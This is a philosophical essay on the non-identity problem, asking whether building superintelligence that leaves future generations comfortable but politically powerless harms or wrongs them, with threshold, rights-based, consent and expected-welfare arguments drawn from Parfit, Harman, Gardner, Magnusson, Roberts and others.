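Threshold accounts look at how well a person lives overall. On the philosopher Lukas Meyer's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, an act harms someone only if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes or allows them to live below the threshold, either by creating them or by lowering their level.
2. They would not be in that state if the agent had not acted in a way that affected them.
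3. If the agent cannot avoid causing harm of this kind, the agent fails to keep it to a minimum.

Philosophers draw the line in different places. Eduardo Rivera-López sets it at a normal quality of life. In *Wrongful Life and Procreative Decisions*, Steinbock (2009) argues for what seems a lower standard, a "minimally decent life" with a reasonable promise of things such as pleasure, learning and relationships. Steinbock thinks that creating a child who is unlikely to have such a life wrongs the child, but uses the word "harm" only for lives so bad that it would be irrational to want them on the child's behalf.

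If the threshold is 50, each person under Build falls short by 10, so Build harms all 10 billion of them. The table compares this with other versions of the example.

| Who lives, and at what levels | Comparative harm from Build | Threshold harm from Build |
|---|---|---|
| Different people: 40 under Build, 70 under Wait | None | 10 each |
| Different people: 70 under Build, 90 under Wait | None | None |
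| Same people: 40 under Build, 70 under Wait | 30 each | 10 each |
| Same people: 70 under Build, 90 under Wait | 20 each | None |

Suppose the people who exist under Build would live at 70, and the different people who would otherwise exist would live at 90. The threshold complaint then disappears, because everyone under Build is above the threshold of 50. Parfit's Q still ranks Build as the worse outcome. Philosophers disagree about whether there is anything wrong with such a choice. *Human Rights, Harm, and Climate Change Mitigation* (2016) argues that attempts to base climate duties on harm or human rights either support too weak a duty or have implausible implications elsewhere, so impersonal considerations must play a prominent part. *Creating Human Beings* argues that in at least some non-identity cases it is not wrong to create the person whose life will go less well. This view is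 most plausible in cases where the less fortunate people still live well, as they do at 70.

It is much harder to believe that lowering the same people from 90 to 70 does them no harm. The encyclopedia gives the example of a thief who steals a rich man's new convertible. The owner stays far above any reasonable threshold, but the thief has obviously harmed him. Meyer therefore proposes a combined view, on which either kind of harm is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Intergenerational Justice* points out that this also fits the law of compensation for injuries, which covers losses to people who remain well off.

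The combined view leaves open how the two kinds of harm add up. If the same people would live at 40 under Build and at 70 otherwise, Build harms them in both ways. On one reading, this makes the objection stronger than if Build had created different people at 40, a result like Parfit's Two-Tier View. On another reading, one kind of harm adds nothing to the other.

The size of a threshold complaint doesn't depend on how good the alternative was. The people at 40 fall 10 short of the threshold whether Wait would have led to lives at 55 or at 5,000. Bans can cause threshold harm too. If superintelligence would lead to lives at 90 and a ban to lives at 40, the ban harms each person born under it by 10.

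### What should the threshold measure?

So far the threshold has measured welfare. Whether the woman in 2250 falls below a minimum depends largely on what we measure. She is comfortable, her basic needs are met, and she has the pleasure and friendships that Steinbock looks for. If we measured income and wealth, she would probably be well above the minimum.

Measuring satisfied preferences gives a less stable answer. She will never get the say she wants in how her country is run, so at least one of her important preferences will go unsatisfied. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that future people may have quite different preferences from ours. If her grandchildren no longer cared about politics, they would do better than her on this measure despite having no more power.

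The philosopher John Rawls offers a measure closer to self-government. He thought each generation must save enough for later ones to establish and keep just institutions. Once those institutions are secure, justice does not require further saving to make later generations richer. Rawls did not discuss the non-identity problem, but the encyclopedia suggests that we can read his principle as a threshold for harm. If just institutions must give citizens real influence, the woman in 2250 falls below that threshold.

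A threshold for welfare and a threshold for self-government can give opposite answers. Suppose superintelligence leads to people who have a welfare level of 70 but no say over society, while waiting leads to different people who govern themselves but have a welfare level of 45.

| | Level | Say in how society is run | Welfare threshold of 50 | Self-government threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 70 | None | No harm | Harm to everyone |
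| Wait | 45 | Yes | Harm of 5 each | No harm |

If lacking a say makes a life worse, the 70 may already include a deduction for it. The two measures would still differ, because on the welfare measure enough health and wealth can make up for having no say, while on the other measure nothing can.

One reason to prefer the welfare measure is that most people in history had little say in how their societies were run. If self-government is part of the minimum, nearly everyone alive in 1300 lived below it, including many who were happy. A defender of the self-government measure can accept this. Serfs were worse off than they ought to have been, but it doesn't follow that their parents did wrong by having them.

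Kulveit and colleagues warn that comfort may not last once institutions no longer need people, which is a more practical argument for including self-government. But this shows only that powerlessness is dangerous. If the AI systems looked after the woman perfectly until she died, she would need some other basis for her complaint, such as a right to self-government.

### Where should the line go?

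Build harms 10 billion people if the threshold is 50, but nobody if it is 35. A government using this account would need a reason to choose one threshold over the other.

One option is to set the line at the average level of a person's contemporaries. But if everyone under Build lives at 40, the average is also 40 and nobody falls below it, so any future would be acceptable as long as everyone in it did equally badly. Another option is to set the line at the level of the people who make the decision. But then the same future lives could fall below the line just because the decision-makers became richer.

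*Enough for the Future* (Meyer and Roser 2009) sets the threshold for harm at having enough. "Enough" could mean having one's basic needs met, which seems a less arbitrary standard because going without them damages anyone, anywhere. A person with no food becomes apathetic, suffers organ damage and eventually dies. This is a good reason to have a threshold, but it probably sets it too low to count the people at 40 as harmed, since they might be much better off than we are. Some philosophers also think the threshold should be especially low for causing a person to exist, so that a life falls below it only if disability or early death drastically limits that life.

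The philosopher Richard Arneson and others object that any line will be arbitrary, and that a tiny difference in welfare shouldn't matter much more just because it crosses one. The second worry is less serious if the complaint grows with the shortfall. If the line is at 50, someone at 49 has a complaint of 1 and someone at 51 has none, which is a small difference. But this doesn't help us choose between a line at 50 and one at 35.

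### Does it matter if nobody is worse off?

Parfit doubts that a person who is not made worse off can be harmed in a "morally relevant sense". If people owe their lives to a decision and are glad to be alive, it is unclear why the decision's bad effects on them should count against it.

Harman replies with the case of a man whom the Nazis imprisoned in a concentration camp. He suffered terribly, but the experience deepened his character and his understanding of life so much that his life as a whole went better than it otherwise would have. He doesn't wish they had left him alone, but they still harmed him, and he can still complain. Harman argues that his suffering is part of what made the imprisonment wrong, so the wrong doesn't lie only in imprisoning him without his consent or in not knowing that he would benefit. The imprisonment would have been wrong, on Harman's view, even if his captors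 had foreseen the benefits and acted for his sake.

This shows that someone can have a complaint about an act that left them better off overall. It doesn't show that the woman in 2250 has one, because the prisoner was worse off in some respects. He suffered horrors he would have escaped if the Nazis had left him alone. The gold bar likewise causes an injury that would not otherwise have happened. The woman would not have been freer or happier in any respect if society had waited, so a critic can accept both examples and still deny that the builders harmed her.

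Her defender can point out that we already count bad states in judging whether a life is worth living. Even people who deny that a doctor harms a child by helping to create it with a painful disease count the pain when they judge the child's life. It would be odd if pain mattered for that judgment but stopped mattering once the total was above zero. Still, this supports Harman's list better than it supports a threshold, since a life at 40 could be pleasant throughout.

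### Can benefits outweigh the harm?

Parallel benefits cancel out only if about the same number of people exist either way. On the total view, Build was better once it led to a trillion digital minds at level 1. Harman would resist this because benefits can be larger than harms without justifying them, as the concentration camp case is meant to show, so adding happy people is not enough to make it permissible to injure others. If the threshold of 50 also applied to digital minds, creating them would make things worse, since each would be 49 below it.

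Preventing a worse harm is a better justification for harming someone than providing a benefit, which is why surgery is permissible. A government might therefore defend Build by saying it will save living people from cancer. But in surgery the same person suffers the cut and escapes the worse pain, whereas under Build one group would escape disease and another would live with the consequences.

Extinction raises a different difficulty, because threshold harm gives us a reason not to create people at 40 but no reason to create people at 70. If superintelligence killed everyone before another child was born, no future person would live below the threshold. Judged only by threshold harm to future people, extinction would then be better than a world of 10 billion people at 40.

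Harman considers a similar choice between letting humanity die out and having descendants who will suffer from radioactive waste. Harman thinks it is permissible to have the descendants, because extinction would be tragic even if we counted only the loss to ourselves and to the last generation. This avoids the conclusion that we must let humanity die out, but only by relying on the interests of people other than those descendants.

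### Parents in poor conditions

If creating someone in a bad state harms them, most parents seem to harm their children. Steinbock raises this objection against John Harris, who thinks that to harm someone is just to be responsible for their being in a disabling or hurtful condition. A woman who smokes during pregnancy and gives her child asthma has harmed the child. On Harris's view, a woman who passes on asthma through her genes has also harmed her child, even though she could have avoided this only by not having that child. Nearly all parents pass on some condition, such as nearsightedness or allergies. Singh (2012), in *Furthering the Case for Anti-natalism*, argues that Shiffrin's account supports the view that having children is almost always wrong.

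Harris replies that parents are morally responsible only if they knew about the risk and could realistically have had a better-off child instead. Steinbock objects that this may show whether parents acted irresponsibly, but not whether they harmed the child they actually had. Steinbock's objection seems right, and Harman's position avoids the problem. On her view, parents do harm their children in small ways, but they usually do nothing wrong, because the harms are not very serious and any other child would have suffered similar ones.

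A threshold account needs the same kind of answer. If the threshold includes self-government, both the woman's parents and the builders created her below it. But any child the parents had would have lived without self-government, so their only alternative was to have no children, whereas the builders could have waited.

Parfit objects that the alternative, rather than the harm, then seems to explain why the act is wrong. Harman discusses two women much like Boonin's Wilma and Betty, one of whom could have had a child without a disability by waiting two months. Both harm their children in the same way, so if only the woman who could have waited acts wrongly, harm alone cannot explain why. Harman replies that harm never explains a wrong by itself, because we always have to ask what could justify it. This is a fair reply, but it makes the future woman's complaint against the builders less personal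 than it first appeared, because whether they wronged her depends partly on whether they could have created other people with better lives in her place.

### Gardner's account

Gardner agrees that creating people can harm them, and thinks Wilma has at least a reason to wait, but rejects the idea that harm is simply a bad state. For example, suppose a stroke leaves Jeeves, a brilliant physicist, with average intelligence. The stroke harms him, although average intelligence isn't a bad state. Harman can accept this case because Harman's list covers only some of the ways to harm people. Meyer's combined view also accounts for it.

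Gardner's other cases are harder for Harman. In one, a surgeon operates on a blind man and gives him dim vision. Dim vision is a disability, so Harman's account seems to imply that the surgeon harmed him by improving his sight. Comparing an individual with healthy members of its species also fails when it belongs to no clear species. Gardner imagines embryos engineered to fall somewhere between humans and goats, and digital minds would raise the same problem.

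On Gardner's own account, an event harms a person if it causes a state of affairs that is a harm for them. A state of affairs is a harm if:

1. it involves some respect in which the person's life can go better or worse for them; and
2. if the person existed and the state did not obtain, they would be better off in that respect.

The comparison is with a world in which the person exists without the bad condition, even if that isn't what would have happened without the event that caused the condition. Gardner's example is Billy, whose mother deliberately selected an embryo with a gene for poor health. Had she chosen differently, Billy would not have existed. But if he had existed without poor health, it would have been because gene therapy had cured him after birth, and he would have been better off. So his poor health is a harm, and his mother caused it. Dim vision is not a harm to Jones,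 because without it he would still be blind.

This is close to how we think about illness. We judge how bad cystic fibrosis is for someone by comparing their life with the life they would have if they could breathe easily and sleep through the night, without asking whether their parents would have had a different child.

The woman in 2250 can make the same comparison. If she existed and had a real say in her society, her life would presumably be better in that respect, so her powerlessness is a harm that the builders caused. She can complain without appealing to a threshold, but then people at 70 or even 90 could also complain about lacking anything that would improve their lives. Gardner accepts that being unable to live to 200, or lacking telekinesis, may count as a harm to most of us.

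To limit such complaints, Gardner adds that the reason against causing a harm is weaker the more inevitable the harm is. Gardner calls a harm more inevitable the more different the world would have to be for the person to exist without it. On this view, a person's lack of telekinesis is very little reason not to create them. The reason not to create Billy is also weaker than the reason not to take a drug during pregnancy that would give a healthy child the same illness, which matches most people's judgements.

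The principle works badly for permanent disempowerment, because the woman would have a weaker complaint if the builders had made her loss of control irreversible. If people in 2250 could easily take control back from AI systems, a world in which she had a say would be very similar to her own. If nobody could ever remove the systems, that world would be very different, so her powerlessness would be more inevitable and the reason against causing it would be weaker. Gardner allows that the size of a harm matters too, but this may not help the woman, since losing control for her whole life is about equally bad for her whether people regain it the day after she dies or never.

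## Can future people be wronged by a decision that did not harm them?

The woman born in 2250 may be able to object without showing that the builders harmed her. Someone who secretly reads your diary wrongs you even if you never find out and your life goes no differently. Many philosophers explain such cases by appealing to rights, and some think rights can also explain what is wrong with creating people in bad conditions. If they are correct, a decision can wrong people who owe their existence to it without making them worse off or leaving their welfare below a threshold.

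### The refused ticket

The best-known example of a wrong without a loss comes from the philosopher James Woodward. *Children's rights and the non-identity problem* (Magnusson, 2018) uses it to defend the rights view. In the example, an airline refuses to sell Smith a ticket because he is black. The plane then crashes and everyone on board dies. The airline's racism saved Smith's life, but he can still complain about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward thinks racial discrimination is wrong because it is unfair and stigmatises people, whatever its effect on their other interests.

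The airline could have respected Smith's right by selling him a ticket, but the builders could not have given the woman in 2250 a say in how her country is run, because she would never have existed if they had waited. Parfit notes that some people would say nobody can violate a right that nobody could have fulfilled.

Woodward argues that it can be wrong to create someone whose rights you know will go unfulfilled, much as it is wrong to make a promise you know you can't keep. If I promise to help you paint your house despite having a heart condition that rules out physical work, I wrong you by making the promise, even though I could never have kept it. The comparison isn't perfect, since a false promise deceives someone who already exists. But it does show that being unable to do otherwise for someone is a poor excuse when I knowingly put myself in that position.

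### The slave child

Gregory Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals* gives the case that best supports the rights view. A couple sign a binding contract with a wealthy man, who pays them $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to be his slave. The child's life is hard but worth living. Without the contract, the couple would have conceived at a different time and had a different child, so the contract does not make this child worse off.

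Almost everyone thinks the couple have done something terrible. On the rights view, what they did is terrible because everyone has a right not to be a slave, and the couple sold this child's freedom before he was born.

This case is harder for impersonal views. On these views, it would have been better to have a free child instead, but that makes selling a child into slavery look like a more serious version of Wilma's failure to take her pills. And if the couple would otherwise have had no child, the contract is an improvement on the total view, as long as it makes nobody else worse off. On the rights view, the contract is wrong in both cases.

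Michael Goodhart makes a similar argument about children born of rape in war, who would not exist without the crime. He calls the wrong done to them "wrongful procreation" and describes it as a violation of their right to enjoy rights.

### Can people who don't exist yet have rights?

The woman in 2250 doesn't exist when the builders make their decision. *Ontology and the Paradox of Future Generations* (Earl, 2011) presents this difficulty as three claims that cannot all be true: we have moral obligations to future generations, future generations do not exist, and we can have obligations only to those who exist. Earl accepts the second and third claims and concludes that we have no obligations to future generations.

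The usual reply starts from an example by the philosopher Joel Feinberg. A criminal hides a bomb in a kindergarten and sets the timer for six years. The explosion kills dozens of five-year-olds, none of whom existed when he planted the bomb. They had no rights at that time, but he knew that children would be in the room and would then have a right not to be killed. As Magnusson argues, a right that someone will have later can give us a duty now. If Earl's third claim rules this out, that is a good reason to doubt the claim.

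The children in the kindergarten would presumably have existed anyway, but philosophers such as Robert Elliot and David Velleman also apply rights to people whose existence depends on our choice. In *Persons in Prospect*, Velleman argues that a child has a right to be born into good enough circumstances, and that having a 14-year-old mother isn't good enough. He calls life a "predicament" for which parents must equip their children.

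This doesn't require possible people to have rights. If we never create someone, we have violated no right of theirs. But if we do create them, they will have the same rights as anyone else, and we may be able to foresee that those rights will go unfulfilled.

Heyd objects that rights belong to particular people, and that the choice determines who these people will be. Magnusson replies that Smith had a right to fair treatment because he was a citizen like any other. If Jones had asked for the ticket instead, the airline would have wronged Jones in the same way. The builders likewise don't need to know who will live in 2250, only that those people will be human beings with the usual interests.

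### Which rights could superintelligence violate?

Defenders of the view disagree about what future people have a right to. *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?* discusses Feinberg's account of "birthrights", which protect a child's most basic interests from being doomed in advance. This standard is very low, and the woman in 2250 would have no complaint under it. The philosopher David Archard sets a much higher standard, which requires that a child be able to enjoy a significant number of the rights in the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child.

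Archard also suggests a way to choose between these standards without inventing special rights for future people. If people alive now have a right to something, future people have a right to be born into conditions where they can have it too. So we can ask whether people today have a right to share in governing their society. Most of us think they do, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes this right. According to Bradley and Saad (2025) in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, it matters because rational agents have a significant interest in having a say over the social arrangements that affect them.

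Suppose a government abolished elections but kept everyone healthy and well fed. Its citizens could still complain, and pointing to their comfort would not answer them. The same is true of the woman's complaint. It would stand even if everyone under Build lived at level 90 instead of 40, since a right to self-government is not a right to a certain amount of welfare.

If the builders made the loss of control permanent, nobody in 2250 can restore her right, and the people who removed it are the obvious ones to blame. A critic might say that she has this right against her own government, and not against people who died long before she was born. This would be convincing if her generation could take control back, because she should then blame the people around her who refuse to do it. Irreversibility therefore strengthens her complaint against the builders, whereas on Gardner's account of harm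 it seemed to weaken it.

The builders might also say that they never meant to disempower anyone. *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?* (2015) argues that a lack of intent isn't a defence, because you can disregard someone's claims even if violating them is only a predictable side effect of your plan.

Future people might also have a right not to live under grave risk. Bradley and Saad assume that taking undue risks with someone can wrong them even if nothing bad happens, as when a drunk driver narrowly misses a child. Suppose that under Build, the AI systems have a 0.1 per cent chance each year of destroying humanity. Someone who would otherwise live for 80 years would have an almost 8 per cent chance of dying this way. Most people would live out comfortable lives, but the builders would have exposed all of them to this risk.

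The woman in 2250 can invoke this right only against dangers that remain during her lifetime. The risk that the original launch would kill everyone was not a risk to her, because she would then never have existed.

She may also benefit from whatever creates the danger. Rendall (2011), in *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation*, imagines a country that builds nuclear weapons to deter an enemy. The weapons keep the peace for eight generations, and then a war kills two-thirds of the population and leaves every later generation struggling in a polluted world. Rendall suggests that the country may not have wronged the people living when war broke out, since they also stood to gain from deterrence and were unlucky. Later generations get the damage without the benefit. By this reasoning, comfortable people who enjoy the medicine and wealth that AI systems provide have a weaker complaint about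 the risk. Their complaint is stronger if they have no way to switch the systems off, because they cannot decide for themselves whether the benefits are worth the risk.

Unlike the person-affecting principle, the rights view treats Build and a ban differently. To have a complaint, the man who dies of cancer at 50 under a ban would need a right to a cure that nobody has invented, and most people think of a right to medical care as a right to treatments that exist. Parfit also denies that people who are already much better off than us have a right to an even higher quality of life. So people who govern themselves at level 70 have no rights-based complaint, even if different people would have lived at 90.

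### Would they waive their rights?

Parfit's main objection to the rights view is that people who are glad to be alive may waive their rights. He describes a man who wrote an angry letter to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother had him when she was 14. He admitted that her age had made things difficult for them when he was small, but he was now glad to be alive. If told that his mother had violated his right to a good start in life, he could reply, "I waive this right". Parfit compares this to a marriage proposal. If I have a right to privacy and ask you to marry me, you don't violate that right by accepting, because I'm glad that you do.

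The builders could not ask future people for consent, but consent sometimes matters even when nobody can ask for it. Surgeons operate on unconscious patients who urgently need heart surgery because they assume the patients would agree. Perhaps the builders could likewise assume that future people would rather exist with some of their rights unfulfilled than never exist.

Parfit admits that not everyone would waive their rights, so those rights may still provide some objection to a policy such as Depletion. If only one in a thousand of the 10 billion people under Build did not waive their right to self-government, that would still be 10 million people, and a society can't build superintelligence only for those who would agree to it.

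Being glad to be alive also doesn't mean accepting everything that made your life possible. Smith is presumably delighted that he missed the flight, but he needn't forgive the airline. In Parfit's marriage example, I want your company, and giving up some privacy is part of having it. The woman in 2250 wants to live, but she also wants a say. Velleman denies that a child who is glad to have been born has waived "his birthright".

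A critic can reply that the airline didn't know the plane would crash. If it had known, and had turned Smith away to save him, he would have little to complain about. The builders, unlike the airline, can know in advance that the woman would not exist if they waited, but they don't build superintelligence to give her a life. An airline that knew about the crash and still turned Smith away out of racism would have wronged him, even though it could predict that he would be glad to have missed the flight.

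Magnusson argues that the comparison with surgery fails too. An unconscious patient already exists and has an interest in staying alive, so we can ask what they would want. Before conception there is nobody whose wishes we could guess. Magnusson adds that even if we could imagine such a person consenting, their consent would not count, because a choice between existing without your rights and never existing is like a robber's offer of your money or your life. This second point is weaker, because a robber threatens to take something you have, while never existing takes nothing from anyone, as Magnusson says elsewhere in the paper.

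That leaves the possibility that people will consent later. Magnusson imagines a cult that brainwashes an unconscious stranger, knowing that he will be grateful when he wakes up. His gratitude doesn't excuse what they did. Magnusson thinks our gladness to be alive is similarly unreliable, since we adapt to bad conditions and wrongly picture non-existence as a loss. This seems too dismissive of the man who wrote to *The Times*, who knew what his childhood had been like and still judged his life worth living. But Magnusson's worry could matter a great deal in 2250. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could give governments far more power over culture. If AI systems had taught people to be content without a say, their contentment would not be good evidence that they had freely given up the right to one.

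The reply that gladness isn't consent can also rule out too much, because nobody consents to being born. *On the Consent-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism* (Magnusson 2026) discusses the argument that having children is always morally problematic because it imposes serious harm on them without their consent. If that argument were right, creating the people who would exist under Wait would be morally problematic too. The rights view avoids this conclusion if lack of consent matters only when someone has a right that will go unfulfilled.

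Some rights may be impossible to waive. If anyone could have asked the slave child, he might have agreed to slavery in exchange for being born, but we don't let people sell themselves into slavery. Rendall argues that we should treat our descendants' rights the same way. People in a weak position often accept deals that benefit them individually but leave their group with less than its fair share, and one remedy is to stop anyone from waiving the relevant right.

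Political rights already work partly this way. You may choose never to vote, but you may not sell your vote or give up your grandchildren's. So even if the woman waived her own right, she could not waive the rights of later generations. But Rendall's argument protects future people as a group. It gives the builders a reason to ignore the waivers they expect, though it doesn't show that someone who sincerely doesn't mind having no say has a complaint of their own.

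Even people who refuse to waive a right can lack a serious complaint. In a case based on one of Parfit's, you are unconscious after a car accident, and a surgeon can save you only by amputating your trapped arm. If you wake up and protest, most of us will still side with the surgeon. A good reply from Magnusson is that you would have died if the surgeon had done nothing, whereas a person who is never created loses nothing. Magnusson also replies that people who create a child in bad conditions are more like a surgeon who deliberately crashed into your car in order to operate. But that surgeon made you worse off than you would have been, which the builders did not do to the woman.

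The waiver objection therefore works against people who are content with the bargain that gave them life, but not against the woman in 2250, who is glad to be alive and still wants her country run differently.

### Does the rights view prove too much?

Suppose an enslaved couple with no hope of escape decide to have a child, knowing that the child will also be a slave. Their child has the same right to freedom as the child in Kavka's case, and that right will also go unfulfilled. If the unfulfilled right is what makes it wrong for Kavka's couple to have their child, then it seems wrong for the enslaved couple to have theirs, which is very hard to believe.

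Magnusson accepts that some people cannot permissibly have children, even when their circumstances are not their fault. Magnusson argues that we already think some people are unfit to raise children, and we don't respond by lowering our standards for how children should live. But it would be harsh to tell the enslaved couple that they may not have children. If the same reasoning applied to the right to self-government, nobody in 2250 could permissibly have children, and humanity would have to die out.

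Hallie Liberto offers a better answer, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Kavka's couple exploit their child by treating him unfairly for their own gain. The enslaved couple exploit nobody, though the people who keep the family in slavery are still to blame. This also helps answer the waiver objection, because people can agree to a deal that exploits them. Rendall gives the example of a doctor who overcharges for a life-saving operation. The patient would accept the price and gains more than the doctor does, but the doctor still takes unfair advantage.

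| Who creates the person | Will one of the person's rights go unfulfilled? | Do they gain unfairly at the person's expense? |
|---|---|---|
| Kavka's couple | Yes, freedom | Yes, they receive $50,000 |
| The enslaved couple | Yes, freedom | No |
| The parents of the woman in 2250 | Yes, self-government | No |
| The builders | Yes, self-government | Only if living people benefit at the expense of later generations |

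Parfit doubted that exploitation could explain what is wrong with Depletion, his example of a community using up its resources, because the community isn't using future people for anything. The couple in Kavka's example need a child to sell, but the present generation would benefit from Depletion even if nobody came after it. Rendall replies that taking more than your fair share is enough to count as exploitation. Building superintelligence could be exploitation in this sense if people alive at the time gained cures and wealth and later generations lost control of their societies as a result.

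But exploitation doesn't cover every case where a right goes unfulfilled. A country might build superintelligence out of rivalry with another and gain nothing from it. The woman in 2250 would have no more say in that decision, but nobody would have profited at her expense. The encyclopedia raises a similar problem about forms of Depletion that don't benefit existing people, or that leave future people much better off than we are.

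The rights view can also handle the enslaved couple by allowing that their right to have children may outweigh the reason against creating a child who will not be free. Rights often conflict, as when one person's freedom of speech threatens another's privacy, so a conflict between rights need not make the theory inconsistent, which is a worry the encyclopedia mentions. The couple's only alternative is to have no family at all, whereas the builders could wait, and they have no comparable right to build superintelligence.

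### AI systems as the people wronged

AI systems could have a similar complaint if they matter morally. Bradley and Saad imagine Emma, a conscious computer emulation based on human brain scans. To make her safe, a company deceives her, erases her memories, makes her suffer and deletes many copies of her. Bradley and Saad argue that it was wrong even to create her, partly because the company could foresee this treatment and knew it would not be mainly for her benefit. The company might use the non-identity argument and answer that her life is good overall and that the realistic alternative was not to create her. Bradley and Saad reply that benefits don't generally cancel out wrongs. For example, supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose. The company also couldn't easily rely on Emma's consent if its training had shaped her to give it. But if the company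 could have created the same Emma and treated her well, there is no non-identity problem, because the mistreatment made her worse off than she would have been.

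## Does it matter that nobody can know in advance who will exist?

When the builders decide, the woman in 2250 is one of countless people who might be born, and the builders cannot tell that Build will lead to her in particular. In the non-identity argument, we judge the decision from 2250, knowing that she exists and would not have existed under Wait. Several philosophers think we should instead judge it only by what the builders could have known when they chose.

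### One chance in a billion

Consider a possible person called Harry. He has one chance in a billion of existing if society builds and the same chance if it waits. If he exists, he will live at level 40 under Build or level 70 under Wait. Counting never existing as zero, his expected welfare is:

Build: 40 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 0.00000004

Wait: 70 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 0.00000007

So Harry's prospects are better under Wait. This argument comes from the philosopher Melinda Roberts, who makes it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with Harry as the child in Kavka's slavery case. Roberts thinks philosophers noticed that Harry was unlikely to exist under the better option, but missed that he was just as unlikely to exist under the worse one. If the chances are equal, we only need to compare how well Harry does if he exists, and he does better under Wait. We don't need to give never existing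 a value, which Heyd would refuse to do.

Suppose society builds superintelligence and, against the odds, Harry is born. His life is at level 40, and if society had waited, he would almost certainly never have existed. For him, giving up that life for a one-in-a-billion chance of a life at level 70 would have been a terrible exchange.

Melinda Roberts (2019), in *Why Wear Blinders?*, answers that this compares how Harry actually fared under one option with how he could have been expected to fare under the other. The same mistake in medicine leads to a contradiction. Suppose a patient has a 10 per cent chance of surviving on either of two drugs, and survivors have a wellbeing level of 40 after drug A and 70 after drug B. If a doctor gives him A and he survives, his actual level of 40 is higher than the 7 he could have expected from B. If the doctor gives him B and he survives, his actual level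 of 70 is higher than the 4 he could have expected from A. Whichever drug he survives on therefore counts as better than the other.

This is a good reply to the question of how the builders should have chosen, but it is less convincing on whether they left Harry worse off. In another of Roberts's examples, you ask a passenger to put on a seatbelt, and the belt strangles them in a freak crash. You did nothing wrong, but you still left the passenger worse off. Conversely, Build might be a bad choice that happened to leave Harry no worse off.

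### What the builders could have done

Roberts therefore also changes the test for harm. Boonin compares Harry's life with what *would* have happened if the builders had chosen differently, whereas Roberts compares it with what *could* have happened. Suppose a doctor gives you a drug that saves your life but leaves you in poor health, when another drug would have cured you completely. The doctor says that if he hadn't given you the first drug, he would have walked out and let you die. Even if that is true, he has harmed you, because he could have given you the better drug.

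In another case, a man called Warren is about to create a child by in vitro fertilisation. For $100, he adds a chemical to the dish that will leave the child, Percy, with an impairment. If Warren hadn't added it, he would have thrown the contents of the dish away. In one sense, Percy owes his existence to Warren's choice, but Warren could easily have left out the chemical and let fertilisation go ahead.

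Similarly, no law of physics prevents a society from waiting and still having exactly the conceptions that lead to Harry. He could then have lived at 70, so Build harms him by 30 on this test.

The doctor can choose the better drug and Warren can leave out the chemical, but nobody could control two centuries of conceptions to ensure that Harry was born. Roberts accepts that we don't blame people for failing to do things they have no idea how to do. If someone's heart stops on the subway, you act well by calling an ambulance, even if open-heart surgery would physically have been possible. Roberts can reply that the builders had no idea how to produce Harry under Build either. That is true, but it makes his existence a matter of luck under both options and doesn't show that the builders withheld anything they were able to give him.

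Greene argues in *Roberts on Depletion* that the harm Roberts identifies is also many orders of magnitude too small to explain why Depletion seems so wrong. In our example, choosing Build lowers Harry's expected welfare by 0.00000003. If each of the 10 billion people under Build has a complaint of that size, their complaints add up to 300. If the same 10 billion people would have lived either way, the total would be 300 billion.

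Counting everyone who might have existed would close the gap, but it would abandon the idea that only effects on people who do or will exist can make a choice wrong. With 10 billion places to fill and a one-in-a-billion chance for each candidate, there are 10 billion billion candidates, and their expected losses add up to 300 billion, but nearly all of them never exist. Roberts could avoid this problem by using the probabilities only to judge the choice and measuring the harm to Harry as 30. His complaint would then be large enough, but it would again depend on an outcome that nobody could have brought about on purpose.

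### When the chances are not equal

The argument does not apply when only one option could have produced the person. A fertility treatment might have side effects for a child, but parents can defend using it if the child could not have existed otherwise. Roberts agrees with Boonin that Wilma does nothing wrong by having Pebbles, because she has no way to give Pebbles sight. The Risky Policy is different because burying radioactive waste doesn't help anyone conceive.

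Superintelligence might resemble a fertility treatment more than nuclear waste does. If only a superintelligence could design a certain kind of digital mind, a permanent ban would prevent any such mind from existing. It would also prevent the birth of any child conceived with a technique that human researchers would never have found.

Within a couple of centuries, almost everyone could owe their existence to technology that would never exist under Wait. If generations are about 30 years apart, the woman in 2250 has 254 ancestors in the seven generations before her, assuming none appears twice in her family tree. Suppose 1 in 100 conceptions under Build depends on such technology. If those conceptions are spread at random, there is about a 92 per cent chance that she or one of these ancestors was conceived that way. She would then have had no chance of existing under Wait, and the builders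 could describe her lack of a say as a side effect of the only choice that could have led to her existence. They could not say this if a society that waited would eventually develop the same technology.

Population size also affects Harry's chance of existing. If his welfare would be 40 under Build and 70 under Wait, Build gives him higher expected welfare if it makes him more than 1.75 times (70/40) as likely to exist. Suppose instead that Build leads to 100 billion people at level 10 and Wait to 10 billion at level 70. His chance of existing might then be ten in a billion under Build and one in a billion under Wait. His expected welfare would be 100 billionths under Build and 70 billionths under Wait, so Build would be better for him. The total view also ranks Build higher. Roberts would not have to accept that ranking, because she denies that missing out on existence is a loss that matters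 morally. But she then needs something more than expected welfare to compare options that lead to different numbers of people.

### "The next generation"

The builders don't know whether Harry will exist, but they know there will be a next generation. Caspar Hare, a philosopher at MIT, thinks this can be enough, because it sometimes matters what would have happened to whoever had been in your position, even if that person never exists.

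*The Interpersonal Comparative View of Welfare* (Harney 2023) quotes Hare's main example, in which Mary is recovering from an illness and can either conceive now or wait and have a healthier child. If she conceives now, she makes things worse for "her future child", whoever that turns out to be. Philosophers call this worse *de dicto*, as opposed to worse *de re*, which means worse for a particular person. Build likewise makes the next generation worse off *de dicto* by 30 each.

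Some responsibilities seem to work like this. A head teacher might decide, for example, to abolish music lessons in five years' time. Musical families would send their children elsewhere, and the pupils who came instead would have had no music lessons at any other school. The decision would leave none of these pupils worse off, but the head would still have made the school worse for its pupils and should have to answer for it.

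Parfit objects that the description refers to different people depending on the choice, as "her child" does in his case of the 14-year-old girl. He argues that no familiar moral principle lets us conclude that a choice is wrong because whoever fits such a description will be worse off. The school case suggests that there may be such a principle for people with a particular role, and a government might have that role towards the next generation. But Parfit's objection still works against a complaint from the people living at 40. They cannot say that they lost 30, because the people who would have lived at 70 are other people.

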